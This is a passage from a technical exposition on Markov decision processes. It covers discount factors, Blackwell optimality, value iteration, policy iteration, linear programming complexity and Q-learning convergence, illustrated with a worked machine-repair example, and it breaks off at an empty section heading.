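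The bound is also loose in the worst case. Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, note that the recursion allows the model to misplace a further ε/2 of the probability at every step, which soon adds up to more than all of it. They instead follow the part of the two forecasts that still agrees, which is at least (1 − ε/2)ᵗ after t steps. With correct rewards this gives

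‖V − V̂‖ ≤ R [1/(1 − γ) − 1/(1 − γ(1 − ε/2))].

For the owner's mistake, the new bound is 42.6 and the old one is 81. At γ = 0.99, the new bound is about 817, while the old one is 8,910, even though no error can exceed 900. The new bound cannot be improved without further assumptions, because Lobel and Parr give an example that attains it. In their example, a state gives a reward of 1 at every step forever, but the model wrongly includes a probability of ε/2 per step of moving to a state with value zero, which has exactly the same effect as extra discounting.

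The agent uses its estimates to choose a policy, so the loss from a wrong choice matters more than the error in the values. The estimated model may undervalue the truly optimal policy by up to the bound and overvalue its own best policy, π̂, by up to the same amount, so following π̂ loses at most twice the bound.

A small change in the estimate of p can raise the actual loss from zero to a large amount. At γ = 0.9, the owner correctly repairs if the estimate is below 31/45 (about 0.689). With an estimate of 0.70, the owner never repairs and loses 5.86 starting from Worn. A cautious agent can plan for the worst probabilities that fit its data, as if an opponent chose them.

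### What the discount factor measures

Economists usually express impatience as an interest rate ρ, with γ = 1/(1 + ρ). A discount factor of 0.9 corresponds to an interest rate of about 11 percent per step.

The other reading, in which 1 − γ is the chance of stopping after each step, works because the process then reaches step t with probability γᵗ. It lasts 1/(1 − γ) steps on average. *Pseudo-MDPs* (2025) applies this reading to attackers who manipulate the Ethereum blockchain's random numbers until a software patch stops them. Each round takes 6.4 minutes, so γ is extremely close to 1. It would be about 0.99999 if the patch came after one year on average.

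The same number, 1/(1 − γ), serves as an effective horizon. At γ = 0.9, a reward of 1 at every step is worth 10 in total, as much as ten undiscounted steps. Rewards beyond the horizon still count, since the first ten steps carry only 65 percent of the total weight. At the repair threshold of γ = 10/13, the effective horizon is 4⅓ steps.

Interpreting a discount factor requires knowing how long a step lasts. If an agent starts making decisions twice as often but still discounts future rewards at the same daily rate, its discount factor must change from 0.9 to the square root of 0.9, about 0.95.

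### Blackwell optimality and long-run average reward

The table shows how the machine's solution changes with γ. The last two columns give the values as weighted averages per step.

| γ | Best action in Worn | V*(Good) | V*(Worn) | (1 − γ)V*(Good) | (1 − γ)V*(Worn) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | Run | 9.33 | 4.00 | 4.67 | 2.00 |
| 10/13 | Either | 15.17 | 8.67 | 3.50 | 2.00 |
| 0.9 | Repair | 32.07 | 25.86 | 3.21 | 2.59 |
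| 0.99 | Repair | 302.01 | 295.99 | 3.02 | 2.96 |

Always repairing is optimal for every γ from 10/13 up to 1. A policy that is optimal for all γ close enough to 1 is called Blackwell optimal, after Blackwell, who proved in 1962 that every finite MDP has such a policy.

The proof starts from the linear system (I − γP)V = r. Its solution is a ratio of two polynomials in γ. Starting in Worn, for example, always repairing is worth more than never repairing by

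(6.5γ − 5) / ((1 − γ)(1 + γ/2)),

which changes sign only at 10/13. Two such ratios are either equal everywhere or cross only finitely many times. There are finitely many deterministic stationary policies, so there is a last crossing before 1, and after it the ranking never changes. *Blackwell optimality in risk-sensitive stochastic control* (2026) adds that the whole range of γ splits into finitely many segments, each with its own optimal policy. The machine has two.

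In the table, the last two columns both approach 3, the long-run average reward per step. A repaired machine runs twice on average before it wears out and then needs one repair, so it earns 6 + 6 − 3 = 9 in three steps. The weights (1 − γ)γᵗ add up to 1 and become more even as γ rises, so the weighted average approaches the ordinary one. A Blackwell optimal policy therefore also has the highest long-run average.

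The converse fails, because the long-run average ignores anything that happens only finitely often. An owner who runs a worn machine a thousand times before first repairing it still averages 3. What the average misses shows up in the differences between values. V*(Good) − V*(Worn) approaches 6 as γ approaches 1, while both values grow without limit. If every state has the same optimal average g, these relative values h solve an equation without discounting:

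g + h(s) = maxₐ [r(s,a) + Σₛ' P(s'|s,a) h(s')].

For the machine, g = 3, h(Good) = 6 and h(Worn) = 0 satisfy it.

Solving the problem once with a large enough γ gives a Blackwell optimal policy, but γ may have to be extremely close to 1. Allamigeon and colleagues cite problems with n states in which the necessary horizon 1/(1 − γ) is on the order of 2^(n/3), so it doubles with every three extra states. The number of states alone does not limit how close to 1 γ must be. The machine's threshold rises from 0.990 to 0.999 when the wear probability rises from 0.79 to 0.799. The bounds of Allamigeon and colleagues therefore also depend on the size of the rewards and the common denominator of the probabilities.

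### Why a smaller γ can help when data are few

An agent that plans with a smaller γ than the true one solves the wrong problem. It may still choose better if its model comes from little data. Jiang, Kulesza and colleagues (2015), in *The Dependence of Effective Planning Horizon on Model Accuracy*, separate the discount factor that measures success, γ_eval, from the one that the agent plans with, γ. They bound the loss of the resulting policy by the sum of two terms. If rewards lie between 0 and R, the shorter horizon costs at most

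R (γ_eval − γ) / ((1 − γ_eval)(1 − γ)),

which is the difference between R/(1 − γ_eval) and R/(1 − γ). The term for estimation error is proportional to R/(1 − γ)² and shrinks as 1/√n, where n is the number of samples for each state and action. Lowering γ raises the cost of the shorter horizon and reduces the estimation error, so the best choice is often in between.

Jiang and colleagues compare this to overfitting in statistics. With the rewards fixed, they count the policies that are optimal for at least one choice of transition probabilities. At γ = 0, barring ties, the only such policy takes the largest immediate reward in every state. The set of such policies never shrinks as γ rises, and it eventually contains almost every policy. A smaller γ therefore leaves fewer policies that errors in the data could lead the agent to choose.

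In tests on 1,000 random MDPs with ten states and two actions, with γ_eval = 0.99, intermediate values of γ could do better than 0.99, and the best γ rose with the amount of data. The bound explains this pattern but is too loose to be used for choosing γ.

Whether a smaller γ helps also depends on the problem, because it makes an owner quicker to reject investments such as repairs, which helps only when the investments are bad. Suppose an owner with a true γ of 0.9 has seen ten runs of a Good machine and estimates p as the share that wore it out. If the true p is 0.8, repairing is never worthwhile, but the owner has a 12 percent chance of wrongly repairing. Planning with γ = 0.8 cuts this to 3 percent. If the true p is 0.5, however, repairing is right, and planning with γ = 0.8 raises the chance of a wrong decision from 17 to 38 percent.

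With an accurate model there is no estimation error to reduce, so a short horizon can only save computing time. In *On Structural Properties of MDPs that Bound Loss Due to Shallow Planning*, Jiang, Singh and Tewari identify features of the rewards and transitions that limit the loss from a short horizon in this case.

### Hyperbolic discounting and changed plans

Psychologists often describe human impatience with hyperbolic weights, such as 1/(1 + t) for a reward t steps away, which gives 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on. The first step of delay halves a reward's weight, but delaying the reward from step 9 to step 10 reduces its weight by only about a tenth.

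Hyperbolic discounting breaks the recursion behind the Bellman equation. With exponential weights, everything after the first reward is γ times another sum of the same kind. With hyperbolic weights, the later rewards have weights 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, which are not a constant multiple of the original weights 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on. The value of a future state then depends on how far away it is, so no single V works at every step. Only weights that shrink by the same factor at each step, γᵗ, avoid this problem.

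With hyperbolic weights, the owner of a worn machine who can afford one repair in its lifetime can keep postponing it forever. A repair at step t gives up 5 at that step and earns an expected extra 4, 2, 1 and so on at the steps after it. Compared with never repairing, a repair now is worth −1.91, a repair at the next step −0.32, and a repair in two steps +0.03. The best time is six steps from now, when the repair is worth +0.19. If the owner applies the same weights afresh six steps later, the best time is again six steps away, so the machine is never repaired. With exponential discounting, postponing the repair by t steps multiplies its net gain by γᵗ, which cannot turn a loss into a gain.

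An owner can use hyperbolic weights without later changing plans. The average of γᵗ over all γ between 0 and 1 is 1/(1 + t), so these weights suit an owner who has no idea how likely the business is to survive each step. After the business has survived six steps, the owner should be more optimistic and weight a reward t steps ahead by 7/(7 + t). Updating the weights this way keeps plans consistent, but the state must include the elapsed time to restore the Markov property.

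### How people choose γ in practice

In principle, γ is part of the problem definition, like the rewards. In deep reinforcement learning, which uses neural networks to estimate values or policies, γ has become partly a setting to tune. *Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) notes that a γ below 1 generally makes training much more stable on complicated tasks, even when the real objective is undiscounted.

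Training for language models usually goes to the other extreme. Yang and colleagues found that nearly all training systems set γ = 1. The model writes its answer in tokens, which are words or parts of words. The state is the text so far, and an action is the choice of the next token. Every answer has a maximum length, so the total reward is finite even without discounting. In many setups the only reward comes at the end, for a correct answer. With γ = 1, that reward doesn't shrink as the answer gets longer, as it would with γ < 1.

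Ayoub, Asadi and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason Efficiently with Discounted Reinforcement Learning*, make use of this to shorten answers. Let a policy succeed with probability q, after L steps on average when it does. For γ close to 1, its value is approximately

q [1 − (1 − γ)(L − 1)].

A Blackwell optimal policy therefore has the highest possible success rate and, among policies with that rate, the shortest successful answers. In their experiments, Ayoub and colleagues applied the discount only to the tokens used for reasoning, and picked the γ that gave the shortest answers without lowering accuracy in training. On school mathematics problems, the 7-billion-parameter model Qwen2.5 kept its accuracy of 91 percent while its average answer shrank from 218 to 170 tokens. This shows that a γ below 1 can shorten answers without reducing accuracy, but smaller values did reduce accuracy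 in a separate test.

Discounting reduced task completion in the experiments of Ma and colleagues, whose models complete tasks across several apps over many turns. Raising γ from 0.95 to 1 increased the share of completed tasks by about 3, 10 and 13 percentage points for models of increasing size. With γ = 0.95, the two smaller models took fewer turns than models trained with a standard method, and the losses were concentrated in the medium and hard tasks, where the missing turns were necessary. At this discount factor, finishing ten turns earlier makes up for a 40 percent lower success rate, since 0.95¹⁰ is about 0.6. Their training method also compares all the turns in a group of attempts with one common average, which further disadvantages turns in long attempts.

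The same pressure to finish quickly is useful in a guessing game. Liu, Sims and colleagues (2025), in *GEM*, trained a model to guess a number between 1 and 50, telling it after each guess whether the number was higher or lower. Smaller values of γ reduced the number of turns towards that of binary search, which halves the remaining range with each guess. Without discounting, a slower method that also finds the number within the allowed turns earns the same return as binary search.

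## Computing the solution when the model is known

Solving the machine's optimality equation took one guess about the better action and two linear equations. With many states, there are too many combinations of actions for guessing to be practical. Programs instead use value iteration, policy iteration or linear programming, all of which need the complete table of rewards and transition probabilities. Below, n is the number of states and m is the number of state–action pairs. The machine has n = 2 and m = 3.

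### Value iteration

Value iteration applies the Bellman operator again and again. It starts from any guess V₀ and computes

Vₖ₊₁ = TVₖ.

Each application is a sweep through every action in every state, which takes about mn multiplications. If V₀ is zero, Vₖ is the best expected discounted sum for an agent with k steps left. The first five sweeps for the machine at γ = 0.9 are as follows.

| Sweep | V(Good) | Worn, run | Worn, repair | V(Worn) | Largest error | Guaranteed error |
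|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.00 | 2.00 | −3.00 | 2.00 | 26.07 | 28.86 |
| 2 | 9.60 | 3.80 | 2.40 | 3.80 | 22.47 | 25.98 |
| 3 | 12.03 | 5.42 | 5.64 | 5.64 | 20.22 | 23.38 |
| 4 | 13.95 | 7.08 | 7.83 | 7.83 | 18.12 | 21.04 |
| 5 | 15.80 | 9.04 | 9.56 | 9.56 | 16.31 | 18.94 |

An owner with one or two steps left should not repair, because too little time remains to earn the money back. With three steps left, repairing is slightly better.

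The last column comes from the contraction property. Each sweep multiplies the largest error by at most γ, so

‖Vₖ − V*‖ ≤ γᵏ ‖V₀ − V*‖.

In the machine example, the initial error is 32.07, and the bound 32.07 × 0.9ᵏ falls below 0.01 after 77 sweeps. The actual error falls below 0.01 after 76. Someone who doesn't know V* can replace 32.07 with 60, the limit on the value of any plan, which gives 83 sweeps. At γ = 0.99, the initial error is 302, and reaching the same accuracy takes up to 1,027 sweeps. The number of sweeps grows roughly in proportion to 1/(1 − γ).

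### When to stop

A program can also bound the error from the size of the latest change. By the triangle inequality and the contraction property,

‖V − V*‖ ≤ ‖V − TV‖ + ‖TV − TV*‖ ≤ ‖TV − V‖ + γ‖V − V*‖,

and therefore

‖V − V*‖ ≤ ‖TV − V‖ / (1 − γ).

*Randomization for Faster Exact Optimization of Discounted Markov Decision Processes* (Graur, Sidford and Tu, 2026) describes this residual bound as folklore. It holds for any V. For example, T changes the values of "never repair" by at most 1.55, so they are within 15.5 of the optimum; the true error is 5.86. The division by 1 − γ is essential because, at γ = 0.999, a sweep that changes no value by more than 0.01 may still leave an error of 10.

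The smallest and largest changes together give a sharper test. Suppose that a sweep raises every value by at least b and at most c. Adding a constant to all values raises the next result by γ times that constant, so the next sweep raises them by between γb and γc, the one after by between γ²b and γ²c, and so on. Adding up all future changes gives

TV + γb/(1 − γ) ≤ V* ≤ TV + γc/(1 − γ).

In the fourth sweep of the machine example, the two values rise by 1.92 and 2.19, so V*(Good) must lie between 31.2 and 33.6, although the current estimate is only 13.95. The midpoints of these ranges are within 0.01 of V* after ten sweeps, whereas the plain iterates take 76 sweeps to get that close. The midpoints converge so much faster because the starting state soon has little effect on which state the machine is in, which makes the errors in Good and Worn almost equal.

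The owner usually wants a good policy more than accurate values. If V is within ε of V*, looking one step ahead from V gives each Q* value to within γε. The greedy action therefore falls short of the best action by at most 2γε, and the greedy policy loses at most 2γε/(1 − γ) in total. With ε = 0.01 and γ = 0.9, that is 0.18. The machine's greedy policy is optimal from the third sweep on, when both values are still about 20 too low. This is possible because an equal error in every state doesn't affect the comparison between actions.

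### Policy iteration

Howard's policy iteration alternates between two steps. The first evaluates the current policy π exactly, by solving the linear system V = r + γPV. The second finds a new policy π' that is greedy for V^π, keeping the old action wherever it ties for best. The method stops when no action changes.

To see why each round improves the policy, note that V^π is a fixed point of T^π, the operator that always uses π's action. The greedy policy does at least as well in one step:

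T^π' V^π = TV^π ≥ T^π V^π = V^π.

Now apply T^π' to both ends again and again. It is monotone, so the inequalities survive:

V^π ≤ T^π' V^π ≤ (T^π')² V^π ≤ …

The sequence converges to V^π', so V^π' ≥ V^π in every state. If the two are equal, then TV^π = V^π, which is the optimality equation, so π was already optimal. Otherwise the value is strictly higher in at least one state, so no policy can occur twice. Since there are finitely many deterministic policies, the method ends with an optimal one.

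In the machine example, policy iteration changes the policy only once. Starting from "never repair", it finds that repairing once in Worn is worth more than running (21.55 against 20), so the new policy always repairs in Worn. That policy is optimal, so the second round changes nothing and the method stops with the exact answer.

The proof also shows that V^π' ≥ TV^π, so one round reduces the largest error by at least as much as a sweep of value iteration would. But each round requires solving a linear system with n unknowns, which takes on the order of n³ operations by ordinary elimination. Many programs apply T^π a few times instead of solving the system exactly.

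### Linear programming

A linear program maximises or minimises a weighted sum of unknowns under linear inequalities. The optimality equation contains a maximum, which is not linear, but "at least as large as the maximum" simply means "at least as large as each entry". Choose a positive weight μ(s) for each state, with the weights adding up to 1, and

minimise Σₛ μ(s)V(s)

subject to V(s) ≥ r(s,a) + γ Σₛ' P(s'|s,a)V(s') for every s and a.

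The constraints are equivalent to V ≥ TV. Applying T repeatedly gives a sequence V ≥ TV ≥ T²V ≥ … that converges to V*, so every V that satisfies the constraints is at least V* in every state. V* also satisfies them, so it is the unique solution for any positive weights.

Every linear program has a partner, its dual, with one unknown for each constraint of the first. Here the dual is to

maximise Σₛ,ₐ r(s,a)x(s,a)

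subject to Σₐ x(s',a) = μ(s') + γ Σₛ,ₐ P(s'|s,a)x(s,a) for every s', and x(s,a) ≥ 0.

The unknown x(s,a) is the expected discounted number of times that the agent takes action a in state s, when its starting state is drawn from the distribution μ. The equation for each state s' sets the expected discounted number of visits to s' equal to the probability of starting there plus the expected discounted number of arrivals. The objective is the total expected discounted reward, and its maximum equals the minimum of the first program.

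The visit counts for the machine, with μ = 0.5 for both states, are:

| Policy | Good, run | Worn, run | Worn, repair | Total reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never repair | 0.91 | 9.09 | 0 | 23.64 |
| Always repair | 6.55 | 0 | 3.45 | 28.97 |
| Best with at most 2 discounted repairs | 4.18 | 3.82 | 2 | 26.73 |

As before, the counts in every row add up to 10. The reward of 28.97 is the average of the optimal values 32.07 and 25.86. At the optimum, an action with a positive count must have no shortfall. Running a worn machine has a shortfall of 0.59, so its count is zero.

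The last row shows an advantage of this method, which can express a limit on repairs with one extra inequality. If spare parts limit the owner to two discounted repairs, the inequality is x(Worn, repair) ≤ 2. Dividing each count by the total for its state turns the solution back into a policy, which repairs a worn machine with probability 2/5.82, or about 0.34. A limit like this one may require the agent to randomise, which is never necessary in an ordinary MDP.

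Without extra constraints, the corners of the set of feasible x are exactly the deterministic stationary policies. A corner has at most n positive entries, one for each equation, and every state needs at least one because its weight is positive. George Dantzig's simplex method for linear programs moves from corner to neighbouring corner, which in an MDP means changing the action in one state. With Dantzig's original rule, the method evaluates the current policy and makes the one switch with the largest gain Q^π(s,a) − V^π(s) over all states and actions. It is therefore a form of policy iteration that changes one state's action at a time, while Howard's version changes the action in every state where a switch gives a positive gain.

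### What "strongly polynomial" means

An algorithm runs in polynomial time if its work grows no faster than a fixed power of the length of its input. For a linear program, that length includes the digits of every number. Leonid Khachiyan's ellipsoid method of 1979 was the first algorithm to solve all linear programs in polynomial time, and Narendra Karmarkar's interior-point method followed in 1984. In both, longer numbers make each arithmetic step slower and can also increase the number of steps. Huiberts, in *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!*, calls such algorithms weakly polynomial.

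A strongly polynomial algorithm takes a number of additions, subtractions, multiplications, divisions and comparisons that depends only on how many numbers the input contains. Dadush, Koh and colleagues (2026), in *Solving Classes of Linear Programs with Strongly Polynomial Straight Line Complexity*, distinguish two versions of this requirement. The first treats each operation on real numbers as one step. The second, for ordinary computers, also requires that intermediate results not become too long. Without that condition, an algorithm could repeatedly square a number, starting from 2, and reach one with about 2ⁿ binary digits in n steps.

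Value iteration is not strongly polynomial, even for a fixed γ. Eugene Feinberg and Jefferson Huang proved in 2014 that no function of the number of states and actions bounds the number of sweeps it needs to find an optimal policy. A near-tie in the machine example shows how the number of sweeps can depend on the digits of the repair price. At γ = 0.9, repairing is optimal if the price is below 50/11, or 4.5454…. Value iteration started from zero first chooses to repair at the eighth sweep when the price is 4.5, at the 13th when it is 4.545, and at the 19th when it is 4.54545. Every two extra digits add about six sweeps, even though the problem always has two states and three actions.

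### Strongly polynomial methods for a fixed discount factor

Yinyu Ye gave an interior-point method in 2005 that solves MDPs exactly, with a step count that depends on n, m and γ but not on the size of the rewards or the digits of the probabilities. In 2011 Ye proved that policy iteration, under both Howard's and Dantzig's rules, is also strongly polynomial for a fixed γ. Later work by Hansen, Miltersen and Zwick and by Scherrer improved the bound for Howard's version to order

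(m/(1 − γ)) log(1/(1 − γ))

rounds. The proof shows that a bad action disappears for good after a limited number of rounds. Let δ be the largest shortfall among the actions that the current policy uses, and suppose that it belongs to action a in state s. The policy's total loss is the expected discounted sum of its shortfalls, so it is at most δ/(1 − γ) in any state. After k rounds the loss is at most γᵏδ/(1 − γ). A policy that still used a in s would lose at least δ when starting there, on the first step alone. Once γᵏ is less than 1 − γ, this is impossible, so no later policy uses a in s.

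At γ = 0.9, eliminating an action in this way takes 22 rounds. Every state keeps at least one optimal action, so at most m − n actions can be eliminated, and policy iteration makes all its changes within 22(m − n) rounds. This bound does not depend on the size of δ or on the number of digits in the rewards. For the machine, the bound is 22 rounds, but policy iteration needs only one.

*Strongly Polynomial Time Complexity of Policy Iteration for $L_\infty$ Robust MDPs* (Asadi, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2026) extends the result for fixed γ to an agent that plans for the worst transition probabilities within given margins of error.

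Graur and colleagues, who presented their work at the Conference on Learning Theory in 2026, turned the elimination of actions into a method of its own. Their algorithm repeats the following steps:

1. Pick a policy π and compute V^π.
2. Replace each reward r(s,a) by Q^π(s,a) − V^π(s). This is potential-based shaping with V^π as the potential, so it leaves the optimal policies unchanged.
3. Set aside actions whose new reward is too negative for them to be optimal, and solve the rest approximately with any available method.
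4. Add V^π back to get estimates V with a known error limit ε. Delete every action for which r(s,a) + γ Σₛ' P(s'|s,a)V(s') − V(s) is below −(1 + γ)ε.

The deletion is safe because an error of ε in the values can change this difference by at most (1 + γ)ε, and the true difference is zero for an optimal action. The second step keeps the computation in the third manageable, because the accuracy of approximate solvers is relative to the largest reward. The original rewards may be far larger than the amount that π loses, but the new rewards are similar in size to that loss. For the machine and "never repair", the new rewards are 0 for both kinds of running and 1.55 for repairing, and the optimal values of the shifted problem are 4.80 and 5.86.

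If π is not optimal, each round deletes at least its worst action, so there are at most about m rounds. Graur and colleagues improve on this by drawing π at random. Each round deletes every action at least as bad as the worst one in π, and with a random π the expected number of rounds is of order n, up to logarithmic factors. With 100 states and 1,000 actions in each, the bound falls from order 100,000 rounds to an expected number of order 100. One version runs in expected time of order (n²m + n^3.5) log(1/(1 − γ)), up to logarithmic factors, so it still depends on the discount factor, but only logarithmically.

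### When the discount factor is part of the input

These bounds are of little use for an algorithm that must handle any γ, because a number of rounds proportional to 1/(1 − γ) can grow exponentially with the length of the input. Writing γ = 0.999999 takes only six decimal digits, but 1/(1 − γ) is then a million, and every further 9 multiplies it by ten.

Howard's policy iteration really can be this slow. John Fearnley showed in 2010 that it can need exponentially many rounds when the aim is the long-run average reward, and Hollanders and colleagues extended this to discounted MDPs in 2012. Their examples rely on random transitions. Zhong and Ye (2026), in *Policy Iteration Is Not Polynomial for Deterministic Markov Decision Processes*, proved the same with no randomness at all and at most two actions per state. (This is the Ye who proved the result for fixed γ.)

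In Zhong and Ye's examples, policy iteration counts in binary. Each d-bit number represents a policy, which chooses at each of d states between a plain route (0) and a detour that earns extra reward (1). The two routes take equally long, and the d states lie one after another around a loop that the agent repeats forever. The detour at each bit is worth about twice as much as the detour at the next lower bit, so setting a bit to 1 is worth more than setting all the lower bits to 1. A larger number therefore always means a better policy.

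A simple loop of this kind would not count, because every bit would switch to 1 in the first round. Zhong and Ye prevent this with a second copy of the number and some auxiliary states. Both copies start at a number b, and five rounds of policy iteration raise them to b + 1:

1. The first copy's states all try the detour, while auxiliary states mark the bits that should be 0 in b + 1. The second copy keeps b.
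2. The marked bits return to 0, so the first copy now holds b + 1. Its route still leads into the second copy's loop.
3. The first copy closes into a loop of its own.
4. The second copy's states discover that the new loop is better than theirs and connect to it.
5. The second copy takes on b + 1 as well, and the connections return to their original positions.

The construction uses 118d + 9 states and takes at least 5(2ᵈ − 2) rounds. With d = 10 bits, that is 1,189 states and 5,110 rounds, and with 30 bits, 3,549 states and more than 5 billion rounds. Even halving the initial loss at one of the states takes exponentially many rounds. A larger version with whole-number rewards from 0 to 88 still takes more rounds than any polynomial in n, so huge rewards are not essential.

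Dantzig's rule avoids this problem. Ian Post and Ye had already proved that it is strongly polynomial for deterministic transitions, whatever the discount factor. In Zhong and Ye's four-bit example, it can go from 0000 to 1000, 1100, 1110 and 1111, changing each bit once. Zhong and Ye leave the switches at other states out of this sequence. Howard's version needs at least 70 rounds on the same example. In each round, it finds the best action for every state on the assumption that the other states' actions stay the same, then makes all the changes at once. Dantzig's rule makes only the most valuable switch and recomputes the values before the next one. Zhong and Ye call the difference a price of "algorithmic anarchy".

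These examples do not contradict the bound for fixed γ, because their discount factor approaches 1 extremely fast as n grows. With 10 bits, 1 − γ is less than 10⁻⁷¹⁵. Ordinary computer arithmetic, with about 16 significant digits, would round this γ to 1. However, *Algorithms with Smoothed Polynomial-Time Complexity for Deterministic Discounted-sum and Mean-payoff Games* (2026) cites a 2023 proof that, on some MDPs with random transitions, policy iteration remains slower than any polynomial even after small random changes to the input.

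### The strongly polynomial algorithm for linear programming

In 1998, Stephen Smale included among his problems for the next century of mathematics the question of whether a strongly polynomial algorithm exists for all linear programs. OpenAI answered it on 24 November 2026 with *Strongly polynomial linear programming*, which gives such an algorithm. Kalai (2026), in *The Polynomial Hirsch Conjecture Is False and Other Big News*, lists it among several results on linear programming that the company published that day. Earlier texts that call the question open, including Graur and colleagues from June 2026 and Dadush and colleagues from 20 October, are out of date.

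The result also implies that MDPs can be solved exactly when γ is part of the input, in a number of steps polynomial in n and m, however close γ is to 1 and however many digits the rewards have. The linear program for V* has n unknowns and m constraints, and computing its coefficients from γ and the transition probabilities takes about mn multiplications. Solving the program gives V*, and a greedy policy for V* is optimal.

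Such an algorithm could not be a standard interior-point method. Dadush and colleagues explain that these methods follow a curve through the interior of the feasible set in straight steps, and that on some linear programs any such path needs exponentially many steps. The algorithm also could not be a simplex method that moves only from corner to corner. Another OpenAI paper of the same day refuted the polynomial Hirsch conjecture by constructing feasible sets in which the shortest path between two corners can have more steps than any polynomial allows.

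That second obstacle does not arise for MDPs. At most n changes of a single action turn any deterministic policy into any other, so a short path between corners always exists, but it is hard to find without already knowing the optimal policy.

Part of OpenAI's algorithm applies directly to equations like Bellman's. *A Polynomial Algorithm for Stochastic Mean-Payoff Games* (Lu, Xiao and Fang, 2026) adapts it to find the fixed point of a contraction, as a step in solving games. The search uses only whether the operator would raise or lower each value in the current guess, and this direction can point away from the solution. For the machine, T turns a guess of 50 for Good and 28 for Worn into 41.1 and 42. The value for Good correctly falls towards its true value of 32.07, but the value for Worn rises, although 28 is already above its true value of 25.86.

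The direction from V(s) to (TV)(s) is always right in the state with the largest error. If V(s) is too low by e there, and no other value is off by more than e, then (TV)(s) is too low by at most γe, so it lies above V(s). The same reasoning applies if V(s) is too high. Since this state is unknown, the search keeps a weighted collection of hypotheses about the answer, gives more weight to those that agree with the observed directions, and uses the weights to choose the next guess. With one state, bisection would suffice. The number of guesses depends on the logarithm of 1/(1 − γ) instead of on 1/(1 − γ) itself, which is the main advantage over value iteration.

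In the adaptation by Lu and colleagues, the upper limit on the number of guesses grows with the 60th power of the number of unknowns, so doubling the unknowns multiplies the limit by more than 10¹⁸. OpenAI's own bound may differ, but this limit suggests that the method is far from practical use.

The new guarantee changes little for someone solving an MDP in practice. Linear programming could already solve any MDP exactly in weakly polynomial time, whatever its discount factor. The guarantee makes a difference only when the input numbers have extremely many digits, and in applications they rarely have more than a few meaningful ones. The rewards and probabilities are also often estimates, and errors in them can easily matter more than the difference between an exact solution and a very accurate one. The result also does not make policy iteration any faster on Zhong and Ye's examples.

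A far more common obstacle is the number of states. A factory with 20 machines, each either Good or Worn, has 2²⁰ states, or about a million. The transition matrix for a single policy has about 10¹² entries, and each additional machine multiplies that number by four. A step count polynomial in the number of states still grows exponentially with the number of machines.

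## Learning the solution from experience

A new owner who does not know the machine's rewards and transition probabilities cannot use the methods above, but can run the machine, repair it and record what happens. Q-learning, which Christopher Watkins introduced in his 1989 doctoral thesis, finds the optimal action values from these records without estimating the transition probabilities.

### The Q-learning update

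The right-hand side of the equation for Q* defines a Bellman operator on tables of action values:

(TQ)(s,a) = r(s,a) + γ Σₛ' P(s'|s,a) maxₐ' Q(s',a').

This operator is also a contraction with factor γ, because changing the entries of Q by at most d changes each maximum by at most d. An agent that does not know P cannot compute the average over next states, but it can sample from it. If taking action a in state s earns r and leads to s', the number

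r + γ maxₐ' Q(s',a')

has the expected value (TQ)(s,a). This works because the maximum is inside the average. In the equation for V* the maximum is outside, so the agent would have to know the averages before it could compare them.

Q-learning moves the entry for the observed state and action part of the way towards the sampled number, which is the target:

Q(s,a) ← (1 − α) Q(s,a) + α [r + γ maxₐ' Q(s',a')].

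The step size α lies between 0 and 1. Value iteration replaces every entry with its exact new value, whereas each Q-learning update moves one entry towards a noisy estimate of its new value and leaves the others unchanged. The target depends on the agent's current estimates, which is called bootstrapping.

Suppose γ = 0.9, α = 0.5 and all three entries for the machine start at 0. The owner runs a Good machine, earns 6 and finds it Worn. Both entries for Worn are 0, so the target is 6, and Q(Good, run) moves halfway there, to 3. The owner then pays 3 for a repair and has a Good machine again. The target now uses the updated Q(Good, run) and is −3 + 0.9 × 3 = −0.3, so Q(Worn, repair) moves from 0 to −0.15.

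### When Q-learning converges

Watkins and Dayan (1992), in *Q-Learning*, proved that the estimates converge to Q* with probability 1 if the rewards are bounded, the table has a separate entry for each state and action, and three further conditions hold:

1. The agent tries every action in every state infinitely often.
2. For each state and action, the step sizes add up to infinity, but their squares have a finite sum.
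3. The transition probabilities and expected rewards never change.

An owner who always picks the action with the higher estimate can violate condition 1. Suppose all estimates start at 0 and the owner first runs the worn machine. Running then has a positive estimate while repairing still has 0, so the owner never repairs. The estimate for running approaches 20, the value of "never repair", and the owner never discovers that 25.86 is possible. A common remedy is to choose a random action in a small fraction of the steps. These random actions do not distort the estimates, because the target uses the highest estimate in the next state, whichever action the owner takes there. Q-learning is therefore an off-policy method, meaning that it learns about one policy from data that another policy produced.

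Condition 2 requires the steps to add up to infinity, so that the estimates can recover from any starting error, and to shrink quickly enough for the noise to average out. Even at the exact solution, the target for running a Good machine is 34.86 if the machine stays Good and 29.28 if it wears out, so with a constant α the estimate would fluctuate around 32.07 forever.

The step size also greatly affects how fast learning is. Using α = 1/k on the k-th visit satisfies condition 2, but an owner who only ever runs a worn machine would then need about five billion visits to reduce the error from its initial 20 to 2. With α = 1/(1 + (1 − γ)k), which also satisfies the condition, 90 visits are enough.

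Watkins and Dayan's proof turns the agent's experience into a card game. Each card records one step's state, action, reward, next state and step size α, and the newest card is on top of the deck. The bottom card lists the initial estimates. To take action a in state s, the player goes down the deck to the first card with that state and action and tosses a coin that lands heads with probability equal to that card's α. On heads, the player collects the card's reward and continues from its next state with only the cards below. On tails, the player discards the card and looks further down for the next match. A player who reaches the bottom card receives the initial estimate for the current state and action, and the game ends.

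The optimal action values of this game are exactly the Q-learning estimates. After the owner's two updates, for example, a player who repairs a worn machine has a one-half chance of collecting −3 and moving to Good, where running has a one-half chance of earning 6. The value of repairing is 0.5 × (−3 + 0.9 × 0.5 × 6) = −0.15, as before. As the deck grows, the game averages over more real transitions, so its probabilities and rewards approach those of the real process, and so do its optimal values.

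In 1994 Tsitsiklis gave another proof, which uses the contraction property directly and treats Q-learning as a noisy iteration that updates one entry at a time. If no entry is off by more than D, then each target, apart from the noise, is within γD of the correct value. Once the agent has visited every entry often enough for the noise to average out, all errors are below a bound only slightly larger than γD. Repeating the argument from this smaller bound shows that the errors converge to zero.

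Both proofs depend on condition 3. If the wear probability changed halfway through, the deck would mix cards from two different machines, and the estimates would no longer have a single fixed point to approach. When several agents learn in the same environment, each agent's changing policy alters the transitions and rewards that the others face. This violates the condition, so the theorem gives no guarantee for any of them.

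### How many samples learning takes

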